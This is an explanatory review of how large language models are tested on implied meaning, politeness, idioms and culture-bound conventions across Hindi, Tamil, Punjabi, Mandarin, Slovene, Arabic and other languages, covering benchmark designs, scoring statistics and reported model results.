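# Evaluating Large Language Models on Implicit, Culture-Bound Language and Values

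## What is implicit, culture-bound language, and how can understanding of it be measured?

Implicit, culture-bound language is speech or writing whose intended meaning goes beyond the words and depends on conventions that a community shares. For example, a Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try") is usually declining it. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions in four Indian languages, explains that native speakers hear this as a polite refusal. A foreigner who knew Hindi vocabulary and grammar but not this convention might well expect the speaker to come.

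Linguists call the study of such cases pragmatics. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and shared conventions. People now use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text, to translate, draft messages and converse, so it matters whether LLMs can make these inferences. Testing this is harder than it looks because a researcher has to decide which ability a question tests and who is entitled to judge the answer.

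### Implicature, indirect speech acts and face

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to systematically study the gap between what people say and what they mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Her sentence does not mean that she isn't going, but Alan now knows she isn't. An implicature is a meaning that an utterance conveys without stating it.

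Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, traced such meanings to a Cooperative Principle, that people who talk to each other normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. Its four groups of maxims call for speakers to give enough information and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). For example, a driver beside a stranded car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. Speakers can also imply something by openly breaking a maxim, as when a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more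 than that, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

Culture affects implied meaning through the background knowledge a hearer needs to work it out. Grice listed this knowledge among the things a hearer relies on, and he required that both speaker and hearer have it and know that they both do. The reference letter is damning only to a reader who knows how warm such letters usually are.

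General principles of cooperation may not explain every implicature. Listeners infer from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, supposedly because a speaker who could have said "all" would have said it. But the same reasoning would let them conclude that it is false that several athletes smoke, and hardly anyone draws that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection alongside a rival view, held by Wayne Davis and by Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, that many implicatures are conventions in the ordinary sense, habits that new speakers learn from existing ones and that could have been different. The rival view seems right about much of ritual politeness. The idea of cooperation doesn't determine whether "I'll try" means refusal or honest hesitation, so a listener must have encountered the habit of using it to refuse. A model can therefore get the Hindi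 reply right either by reasoning about the situation or by having stored a stock phrase, and we cannot tell from one correct answer which it did.

Context can help separate them, because a speaker can cancel an implicature. If Barb had added, "But I might be able to leave early," she would no longer have conveyed that she was staying away. Likewise, if the Hindi speaker then asked what time dinner starts, her reply would sound much less like a refusal. A test that includes each remark with and without the added words can show whether a model's interpretation changes when it should. Grice also conceded that the list of possible explanations for a remark may be open. In that case, what the speaker implied is indeterminate, and a question with exactly one correct answer cannot reflect that.

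Implicature overlaps with the indirect speech act, which is a request, refusal, offer or complaint in the form of something else. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) gives the example "I want you to do it", which states the speaker's wishes in order to make a request. "Can you open the window?" has the form of a question about the hearer's abilities, but English speakers use it as a request so routinely that they can put "please" in the middle of it. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* also discusses "It's cold in here", which can be a request to close the window even though the speaker mentions neither the window nor a request. Hints like this are probably a harder test for a model, because the form of the sentence gives so little indication of what the speaker wants.

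Why do people go to this trouble? The most influential answer is that of Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who built it on the idea of face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish that others like and approve of one; negative face is the wish to act without imposition. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, and a refusal threatens the positive face of whoever asked, so "I'll try" spares the host something that "no" would not. Brown and Levinson put the weight of a threat as a sum, which Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reproduces with the caution that its inventors meant it as an approximation:

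W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the rank of the imposition in their culture. Borrowing a pen from a friend scores low on all three. Asking a manager for a week's leave at a day's notice scores high, and the speaker will probably apologise, hedge and explain. Two people who agree about D and P may still disagree about R, and then one hears rudeness or grovelling where the other intended ordinary courtesy.

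Brown and Levinson studied Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English in detail, and claimed that the principles underlying polite speech are universal. Critics argue that the theory relies on a Western regard for individual freedom from interference. Offers illustrate the dispute. Brown and Levinson hold that an offer threatens negative face because it presses the hearer to accept or decline and may leave a debt to repay. Koutlaki (2002) starts from that claim and looks for a framework that better fits Persian data. Where custom obliges a host to offer food several times and a guest to decline at first, failing to offer may well cause more offence than offering.

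Misunderstandings between communities can therefore arise in two ways. The linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished them in 1983, and Abbaschian discusses them in a survey of how communication fails. A listener may misinterpret the wording, as when someone takes "I'll try" for a promise. Or the listener may understand the words but misjudge what the situation calls for, as when a guest accepts the first offer in a house where good manners require refusing it.

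### High-context and low-context communication

The anthropologist Edward Hall drew a broader contrast between high-context communication, where much of the meaning lies in the relationship and in what both sides already know, and low-context communication, where speakers put it into words. Researchers commonly cite Japan as high-context and the United States as low-context, and there is evidence of a difference. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails in their own language to a supervisor they had known for years, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. When participants wrote without AI help, the Japanese employees used significantly more signs of indirectness and of softening per hundred words than the Americans, such as apologies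 and polite request forms.

The usual objection to Hall is that the contrast treats cultures as uniform. Even if the averages differ, many Japanese people may write bluntly and many Americans indirectly. Every email in this experiment also went to a boss, so the result doesn't show how the same people write to a sister. Style can also shift easily. When Sakai and colleagues offered participants a ready-made AI draft, the emails moved towards the draft's style, most of all when it clashed with the norm of the writer's country. In the Stanford lecture slides *Culture and Values in LLMs*, Yang describes culture as learned and constantly under construction, and asks how finely to divide it. In one of Yang's examples, from the word-association game Codenames, younger players in the United States connect "undertaker" with a wrestler, while players in India connect "match" with cricket. The American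 example already divides one country by age.

"High-context" is therefore best treated as a rough guide. Anyone who writes a test item about what "Japanese speakers" mean by a phrase still has to specify how old the speakers are, where they are from, and whom they are talking to.

### What a test can target

Four abilities often go under the single name of cultural competence, and the Hindi invitation is enough to pull them apart.

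Knowledge of customs is the simplest kind of understanding to measure. A researcher can ask a model whether Hindi speakers tend to avoid a flat "no", which a reference book could answer. Yang objects that people use language models in concrete situations, and argues that questions should come from such situations. Instead of asking whether people tip in Japan, the researcher has a backpacker ask how to show thanks in a Japanese restaurant. That is a better question, but answering it still mainly requires knowing a fact about tipping.

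To test the understanding of implied meaning, the researcher shows the model the invitation and the reply and asks whether the woman is coming. A model might accurately describe the Indian dislike of blunt refusals and still wrongly conclude that she is coming. A model that doesn't know the custom could also answer correctly if the context makes the refusal obvious.

Producing a fitting reply is a separate task, in which the model writes the host's next message. The host could press her once more, let the matter drop gracefully, or ask for a definite yes or no. Several replies would be acceptable, but some would embarrass her, and the choice depends on how well the two know each other. The model needs to understand the refusal to write a good reply, but it could understand the refusal and still reply badly.

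Cultural values are what the members of a group hold to be good, proper or important, as distinct from facts about their customs. An example is the belief that sparing a host's feelings matters more than giving a clear answer. A researcher can ask a model whether it agrees, ask it to predict how people in Lucknow would answer, or show it a story and ask what the speaker cares about. The first method tests which values the model itself expresses, while the other two test whether it can recognise other people's. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can hold values at all, but in this research, saying that a model has values usually means only that its answers lean consistently one way.

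### Test formats and graders

In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of interpretations. For the Hindi reply, one option would be that she is politely declining, and another that she intends to come. The second is a literal distractor, a wrong option that takes the utterance at face value, included to detect models that understand only the literal meaning. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but random guessing scores 25% on average with four options, and the list includes the correct interpretation, which people in a conversation have to work out for themselves.

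An entailment judgement removes the list of options. The model reads a premise (the woman's reply) and a hypothesis ("She will attend") and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In logic, a sentence entails another only if the first cannot be true while the second is false, and conversational implicatures are typically not entailments. So "I have to work" is strictly neutral about whether Barb goes to the party. A test author who wants "contradiction" for the hypothesis that she is going has to make clear that the labels concern what she conveyed. Otherwise a model may lose marks for correctly applying the logical definition.

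Letting the model reply freely comes closest to ordinary use, but free replies are the hardest to grade. The standard tool for measuring values is the opinion survey, which presents statements with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers compare the model's answers with those of people in a given country. Survey items have no correct answer, so the comparison measures only how closely the model matches a particular group of respondents.

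Closed formats can be graded with an answer key. This is perfectly consistent, but the key reflects its author's beliefs, including mistakes and regional habits. Free replies need human raters, an automatic metric or an LLM judge. Human raters from the community can notice things the instructions omit, but they cost money and disagree with one another. An automatic metric is a formula or small trained program that scores a text, often by its similarity to a reference answer, which is a correct answer or a description of the expected behaviour. Similarity can be misleading, since replacing "try" with "come" in "Let's see, I'll try" changes only one word but removes the refusal. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually using a rubric, which contains written instructions and a grading scale. It can handle answers that nobody foresaw, but it may lack the cultural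 understanding being tested.

Whatever the test format, the most useful comparison for a model's score is a native-speaker baseline, the score that native speakers get on the same test. If they reach only 80%, a model at 78% is doing well, and some of the items may be bad. The number of items also matters. A model that gets 14 out of 20 right scores 70%, but the 95% confidence interval, by a standard calculation, runs from about 48% to 86%, so differences of a few points on a short test mean very little.

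### Agreement, correlation and score bias

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders each accept 90 of 100 answers, as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A accepts | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 answers, so raw agreement is 88%. That sounds good until one works out how often they would agree without reading anything. If each accepted 90% of the answers at random, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

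kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If each grader had accepted 50 answers, and they had agreed on 44 acceptances and 44 rejections, raw agreement would again be 88%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. So when nearly every answer on a test is acceptable, a low kappa means there is little evidence that the graders agreed about the rare bad answers, which are often the ones of interest. The graders may still have been careful. Among related statistics, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two graders and missing grades.

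When one grader's verdicts serve as the standard, precision and recall are more informative. Suppose people find 20 of 100 replies culturally inappropriate, and an LLM judge flags 10, of which 8 are among the 20. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8/10 = 0.80. Recall is the share of inappropriate replies that the judge flagged, 8/20 = 0.40. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here, closer to the lower figure than the plain average of 0.60. F1 also depends on which verdict is being detected. In the table above, with A as the standard, B's F1 is 0.93 for accepted answers and 0.40 for rejected ones, so a paper that reported only the first figure would overstate how well B detects errors.

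For grades on a scale, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rho does the same for the rank order of the answers. Both run from −1 to 1, and both ignore the level of the scores altogether. Consider an invented case, with five replies on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Reply | People | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
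| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

The judge ranks the replies exactly as people do, and both correlations equal 1. But it never gives the same score as people do, and its average is 3.8 while theirs is 1.8. This 2-point difference is the judge's score bias, its systematic tendency to score higher or lower than the people it stands in for. If the pass mark is 3, people pass one reply and the judge passes all five, so kappa for the pass-or-fail verdicts is 0. This judge would work well enough for choosing the best of several models, but it would be useless for deciding whether any of them was fit to talk to customers.

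A judge can also have the opposite problem, with no score bias but a poor correlation. If it gives the same five replies 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1, its average is 1.8, the same as the people's, so the score bias is zero. But r is about −0.43, and the reply that people liked best gets the lowest mark. Researchers therefore have to report correlation, agreement and score bias separately, because none of them can be calculated from the others.

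### Reliability and validity

All these figures describe how scores relate to other scores. A measurement is reliable if it is repeatable, meaning that the same judge would give the same reply the same mark tomorrow, or that a second rater would give the same mark as the first. It is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. An LLM judge that gave top marks to every long reply containing an apology would be reliable, but it would fail as a measure of politeness wherever a close friend would find a long apology cold.

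High agreement among human raters does not establish validity either. The people whose judgements serve as the standard, called the reference pool, stand in for a community but may come from a narrow part of it. If three graduate students in Delhi agreed almost perfectly that "try karungi" means no, that would be good evidence of how people like them use the phrase, but rather weak evidence of how their grandparents use it.

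## Can models work out what a speaker means but does not say?

At least one language model now picks the intended meaning of an English or Mandarin remark from a list about as often as native speakers do. Most of the models tested alongside it do much worse, and they tend to choose the literal meaning when they are wrong. There is less evidence for smaller languages, partly because good test questions are hard to write and even harder to translate.

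### The first tests, in English

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply amounts to yes or no, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" answered with "I wore gloves". They completed each exchange with "which means yes" and "which means no", and for most models they checked which version the model gave the higher probability. People averaged 86.2%. Models that had only learned to predict text scored around 60%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, scored 82%, and it reached 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples of reasoning. Models kept failing on the exchange in which "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered with "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus.

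Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used questions with several wrong answers, each representing a different mistake, to show how a model went wrong, which a yes-or-no test can't do. In one question, a woman sees her husband Nate heading for the door, gestures towards a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. The literal distractor is that she wants to know his plans, and another wrong answer, that he should bring his friends over, is only loosely related to going out. When they made mistakes, both the best models of the time and the 374 people in the comparison mostly chose the literal distractor. The models did worst on jokes, irony and replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims.

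Hu and colleagues also shuffled the words of each story, and the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks. This suggests that the models relied partly on individual words rather than on following the story.

### Moving a test into another language

In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) describe translating English questions about implied meaning into Slovene with their students. In one question, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester," meaning that she seems artificial. In the Slovene version, the mother says that the girlfriend is playing "blind mice", a phrase that here implies she isn't being quite sincere. Another question was a joke about a French mime who died, of whom the doctor says, "He went quietly." The joke doesn't work in Slovene because the word for "quietly" doesn't also suggest a peaceful death.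 The Slovene version is about two circus clowns who were sacked on suspicion of theft and left "without a circus", meaning without a fuss.

When such an item is translated word for word, a model may reason well about the speaker but still fail because it does not recognise the reference. A Slovene reader would have the same trouble. The test then measures knowledge of foreign idioms, mimes and fabrics, and will probably make models look worse in Slovene than they are.

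Poor adaptation can pass from one translation to the next. In one item, a woman who lives in the Middle East spends a holiday at a forest resort in the United States and reports, "It was so green." The intended meaning is that she didn't enjoy it, but an English speaker may not hear the remark as a complaint. The item belongs to a set that researchers first wrote in Korean. Brglez and Vintar found the English version so badly adapted in places that they had to consult versions in other languages to see what a speaker meant.

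The remedy is cultural adaptation, which means rewriting an item to preserve its implied meaning, not only its wording. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) turned this into a fixed procedure for a benchmark of 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 items are short written scenarios from the collection that Hu and colleagues used, and 718 are brief exchanges from the same source as those of Ruis and colleagues. Three language models each proposed a Chinese version of every written scenario, with Chinese names and natural expressions. For metaphors, the prompt also included an instruction to identify the underlying comparison first and preserve it. Human annotators scored the versions for fluency, preservation of content and whether each wrong option still represented the same mistake. They then revised the best one by hand. Cao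 and colleagues dropped five jokes because the puns wouldn't survive adaptation.

A second annotator scored a sample of the versions and came within one point of the first annotator in 97.4% of judgements. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, but the leniency matters less than usual because people revised the chosen version. The brief exchanges got less care, as only one model adapted each exchange and a person checked the result.

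Even a well-adapted item contains a situation an English speaker thought of. It can't test a habit that exists only in Chinese, and a model might solve it by way of English, as Brglez and Vintar suspect of their own items. Cao and colleagues therefore added 60 items per language from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese. These items are closer to how people speak each language, but the English and Chinese items no longer match, so a difference between scores might reflect the programmes.

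### Written scenarios and television dialogue

In one television item, Mark tells Tom, who has just arrived, that he is ready to go home. Tom objects that he only just got there. "Good, perfect timing," says Mark. The correct answer is that Tom can now drive him home. The other options carry labels for the kind of misreading:

- Mark is pleased that their timing coincided (literal).
- Mark thinks Tom should have come earlier to make the most of the evening (a hidden meaning, but the wrong one).
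- Mark is congratulating Tom on arriving in time (an association with the words of the scene).

A fourth label, non-sequitur, covers answers that have nothing to do with what the speaker intended.

Cao and colleagues tested eight models on written scenarios and television dialogue. Only humour, irony and broken maxims appear in both. On these three phenomena, average accuracy in English fell from 65% on the written scenarios to 50% on television dialogue. In Chinese it fell from 61% to 48%. Every model did worse on television dialogue in both languages. To see how hard the television items were for people, the researchers also tested ten native speakers of each language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these speakers and a selection of the models.

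| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
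| Average of all eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored higher than the native speakers in five of the six columns and one point lower in the sixth, even though Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised its built-in reasoning. Most other models scored far below the native speakers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B got 10% on Chinese humour, where guessing among the five options would average 20%.

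Each column has only 20 items, so one item is worth five points and the difference between 90 and 91 is not meaningful. The native speakers were University of Cambridge students whom the researchers asked to go with their first interpretation. Older or more careful people might have scored differently. The humour column is the least convincing. Its "correct" ending is the one in the script, and native speakers chose it only two-thirds of the time, perhaps because some found another ending funnier. Gemini may have done better because it can interpret jokes, because it can predict how sitcoms usually go, or because its training data included the scripts. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes, but kept the wording of the dialogue and took the English text from a public website.

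The drop in models' scores from written scenarios to television is also hard to interpret. It may show that models struggle to combine clues from several turns of conversation, as Cao and colleagues suggest. But they collected native-speaker scores only for the television items, so we don't know how much people's scores would have dropped. The written English scenarios were also older and publicly available, which may have given the models an unfair advantage.

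Averaged over all tasks, the eight models scored 66.8% in English and 63.5% in Chinese, but the gap depended on where the models were developed. The four models from Chinese developers did better in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%), while the four from American developers did worse (56.3% in Chinese and 66.1% in English). This interaction between a model's origin and the test language remained statistically significant when the researchers left out any one model. But three of the four American models are Llamas, which scored 11 to 15 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the fourth, Gemini, scored less than one point lower. Training data is a more likely explanation than nationality, since only about 8% of the data for Llama 3 was multilingual. Cao and colleagues treat the result as describing only these eight models. Still, a model's Chinese score is a better guide than its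 English score when choosing a model for Chinese users.

### Items written in Indian languages

For VakyArth, the benchmark with the Hindi "I'll try", Singh and colleagues had one native speaker each of Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam write items from scratch, 578 in total, instead of adapting existing ones. Apart from the translation exercises, 374 items test comprehension through multiple choice or entailment judgements. They cover implicature, indirect speech acts, social conventions, coherence and deixis, the use of words such as "here" or "tomorrow" whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. The researchers tested five models with downloadable weights and 8 to 111 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

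In a Tamil item, the mother of the house tells guests who are about to leave, in effect, "Wet your hands and go." The models must choose what she told them to do from four options: wash their hands, eat there, go home and eat, or bathe before leaving. Tamil speakers know the phrase as an invitation to stay for a meal, which guests can gracefully decline. None of the five models chose that answer. Two chose washing hands, and three chose going home to eat. Those three apparently connected wet hands with food but took "go" literally.

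In a Punjabi entailment item, a father angrily tells his son, "I have told you 100 times, don't play ball inside the house." The hypothesis is that he has said so exactly 99 times before. Singh and colleagues count "contradiction" as correct because the number is an exaggeration. Only Gemma-4-31B gave that answer. Three models chose "entailment", which takes the number literally, and one chose "neutral". "Neutral" is easier to defend than "entailment", since a father who means "very often" hasn't ruled out any particular number.

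In another Punjabi item, an aunt tells the speaker, "You look quite thin," and the hypothesis is that she was mocking the speaker's health. The expected answer is again "contradiction", because such remarks from an elder conventionally express concern. Singh and colleagues write that all five models took the remark for mockery, but their printed answers show that only Llama did. The other four chose "neutral", which means they missed the convention but did not read the remark as mockery, a difference that would matter in a real conversation.

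Every model scored higher on multiple choice than on entailment in every language. Gemma-4-31B, the best overall, got 86% on multiple choice and 43% on entailment, while Command-A got 74% and 46%. Singh and colleagues conclude that a list of interpretations helps models recognise a meaning that they can't infer unaided. That may be true, but the entailment scores are suspiciously low. The correct label was "contradiction" for 57.5% of the items, so always answering "contradiction" would have beaten all five models. The models may have misunderstood the task, and not only the speakers. Each prompt included three worked examples, and at least one Hindi example showed that the labels concern implied meaning. In it, A asks whether the food is ready, B replies that he had just gone to the market, and "The food is ready" is labelled a contradiction. Three examples may be too few to overcome a tendency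 to use the labels in their logical sense.

These results are best treated as revealing failures, not as a ranking. The 374 items cover 40 combinations of language, phenomenon and format, about nine in each, so a single item can move a score by 11 points. Each language's answer key also rests on one author's usage, although the whole team reviewed every item. Singh and colleagues report no native-speaker baseline for the comprehension items. This is a serious gap because about a quarter of the entailment items, and 42% of those on social conventions, were missed by every model they counted. Those items may require the hardest inferences in the benchmark, or they may have the most doubtful answer keys.

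The main tests used Latin letters, as people in India often do when they type. When the researchers repeated the multiple-choice items in each language's own script, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%, so some of the errors probably came from trouble reading the languages in Latin letters. The five models also don't include the strongest commercial ones, which may not fail in the same way, given Gemini's results in Chinese.

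### Do models read too literally?

When the models in VakyArth got a multiple-choice item wrong, they picked the literal distractor 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On entailment items whose correct answer was "contradiction", they answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and were right only 23.1% of the time. Singh and colleagues interpret both results as a systematic preference for the literal meaning.

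The multiple-choice figure shows that the models' errors aren't random, but it doesn't show that models are more literal than people. Test writers design literal distractors to be tempting, and people who make mistakes may choose them too. The entailment figure could also come from a bias toward answering "entailment". The models' 78.8% accuracy on items where that was the correct label is consistent with such a bias.

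PILAPS, unlike VakyArth, compares models with humans. On the television items, models' wrong answers were more often literal than native speakers' wrong answers in all six combinations of language and phenomenon. The difference was small for English maxims (65% against 60%) and large for Chinese irony (76% against 15%). However, native speakers made only 20 errors on Chinese irony, so their 15% is three answers. Overall, the evidence favours a real bias towards literal readings in these models, but the size of that bias is very uncertain.

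Prompts can change the literal share of errors. Cao and colleagues compared plain questions with two kinds of prompt that made a model write some reasoning before it answered. Chain-of-thought prompts asked the model to think step by step, while theory-of-mind prompts asked what the speaker was thinking, feeling or intending. The table gives the literal share for each, in per cent.

| | Plain question | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
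|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, written scenarios | 78.9 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| Chinese, written scenarios | 66.0 | 67.0 | 60.4 |
| English, television | 52.4 | 54.7 | 50.7 |
| Chinese, television | 47.0 | 50.9 | 46.2 |

Prompting models to think step by step made their errors slightly more literal, while prompting them to think about the speaker made them less literal. On television dialogue, theory-of-mind prompts also raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average, while chain-of-thought prompts barely changed it. Part of the benefit may come from a hint in the prompt. The most successful wording asked what the speaker intended "beyond the literal meaning", and the literal option is always wrong in the tasks with labelled errors, so a model could score higher by ruling out that option without understanding the speaker. As literal errors fell, other misreadings made up a larger share of the mistakes.

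Tests can guard against this by including speakers who mean exactly what they say. A fifth of the items in SloPragEval, the larger of the two Slovene benchmarks, have such speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97% of them right when prompted in Slovene, slightly above the human average, so it wasn't finding hidden meanings everywhere.

Conditional sentences offer another way to detect literal reading. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one example, Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, and the lawn has not been mowed. Logic does not settle whether Paul got the money, since he might have earned €50 some other way, but people tend to hear "only if" and say he did not. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in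 the oven" has the same form, but it implies that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. People made both inferences in all four languages. Some models followed the logic perfectly and ignored the implied meaning, while others interpreted every conditional the same way.

Morosi and colleagues call this tendency to rely on form and neglect context a "Decontextualization Bias". This bias fits the errors in PILAPS and VakyArth well. But the 25 models ranged from GPT-5 to small, old ones such as Falcon 7B, so a general claim about "models" averages over very different systems.

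### What stronger models still get wrong

Strong models now get nearly perfect scores on the older material. GPT-5 scored 99% on SloPragMega, the smaller Slovene benchmark, and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 97% on the written English scenarios of PILAPS. These results are not fully independent, because both sets derive from the English collection that Hu and colleagues used. Brglez and Vintar acknowledge that models may have seen the original items in training.

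SloPragEval is harder. Fifty-seven volunteers each answered 50 of its 300 items and averaged about 85%, while GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene instructions and 82% with English ones. People and GPT-5 both got only about two-thirds of the items that break the maxim of Manner right, which suggests that obscure remarks are hard to interpret in general. The clearest gap was in Quantity, where a speaker says too little or too much, as in "It was so green." People got more than 80% of these right and GPT-5 less than 70%. To understand what a speaker has left out, a listener has to know how much people normally say, and GPT-5 seems to have been weaker at this than its overall score suggests.

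Models can also over-interpret what a speaker says. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept the wording of an English question fixed and changed the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" can be a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host sitting beside a draught, but it can mean something quite different in another setting. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, against 88% for people. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to go down. A model read this as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

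Whether models read too little or too much into a remark depends partly on the answer options they are given. PILAPS and VakyArth include the literal meaning as a tempting wrong option. In DRInQ, most of the wrong options are hidden meanings that would fit some other situation, so most mistakes have to be of that kind. In both kinds of error, the model misjudges how much the situation supports. The two failures would feel very different to a user, since one assistant would miss a hint and the other would see insults in an offer of help.

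The 21-point gap in DRInQ overstates how far these models trailed people in general. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which guarantees a high human score, and they chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with people about them. On all 819 items, GPT-4o scored up to 82%, though it had helped write them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well have narrowed since. Telling a model to be charitable, or not to conclude more than the context supports, helped small models considerably but large ones hardly at all.

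Multiple-choice tests also leave out the vagueness of many real hints, however good the distractors are. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, used a party game in which one player sees a number between 0 (hot) and 100 (cold) and gives a clue, and another player guesses the number. For a target of 70, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. Over 100 such problems in English, the strongest models came about as close to the target as people did, and the best model from each developer usually had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But people's guesses varied more than any model's. A model can therefore predict how people interpret a clue on average but underestimate how much their interpretations differ.

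## Do models understand proverbs, idioms and allusions, or only recognise them?

An Egyptian proverb warns people not to sell water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that they shouldn't try to outsmart experts. A language model that explains the proverb correctly may have inferred its meaning from the image of a trader with no customers. But the explanation may also have been in its training data, which includes many books and websites that list well-known proverbs with their meanings, so a good score may reflect memory. This problem affects any test that uses published material, but it is especially serious for proverbs, idioms (fixed phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their words) and allusions (references that rely on the reader to recognise a source).

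Relying on memory is legitimate, however, because nobody can deduce the meaning of "kick the bucket" from its words, and an allusion works only for someone who remembers what it alludes to. It is more useful to test what a model can do with an expression beyond repeating its explanation. Someone who understands a proverb can tell whether it fits a situation and will notice if a changed word reverses its meaning.

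### Using an idiom instead of explaining it

Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, compared how well models understand idioms with how well they use them. Their dataset, Kinayat, contains 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a 1949 book. To test understanding, they asked 22 models to choose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of an idiom. To test use, they asked which of two idioms fitted a sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drafted the sentences for 150 of the more familiar idioms, and a native speaker changed or replaced about half of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 150 idioms for some of the models.

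| | Choosing the explanation | Choosing the explanation, with a sentence as context | Choosing the idiom for a sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 96.7 | 63.3 |
| ALLaM-7B (an Arabic model) | 85.3 | 93.3 | 68.7 |
| Average of all 22 models | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.5 |

The models were 14 points less accurate on the test of use than on the test of understanding. Guessing scores 50% on both tests, so their average lead over guessing was half as large on use. Every model did worse on use.

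The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the two tests have different kinds of wrong options. GPT-4.1 generated the incorrect explanations for one test, while the native speaker selected the incorrect idioms for the other from the dataset. More than one real idiom may suit a sentence, and without native-speaker scores we can't tell how often that happened. The results also cover only models from 2024 and 2025.

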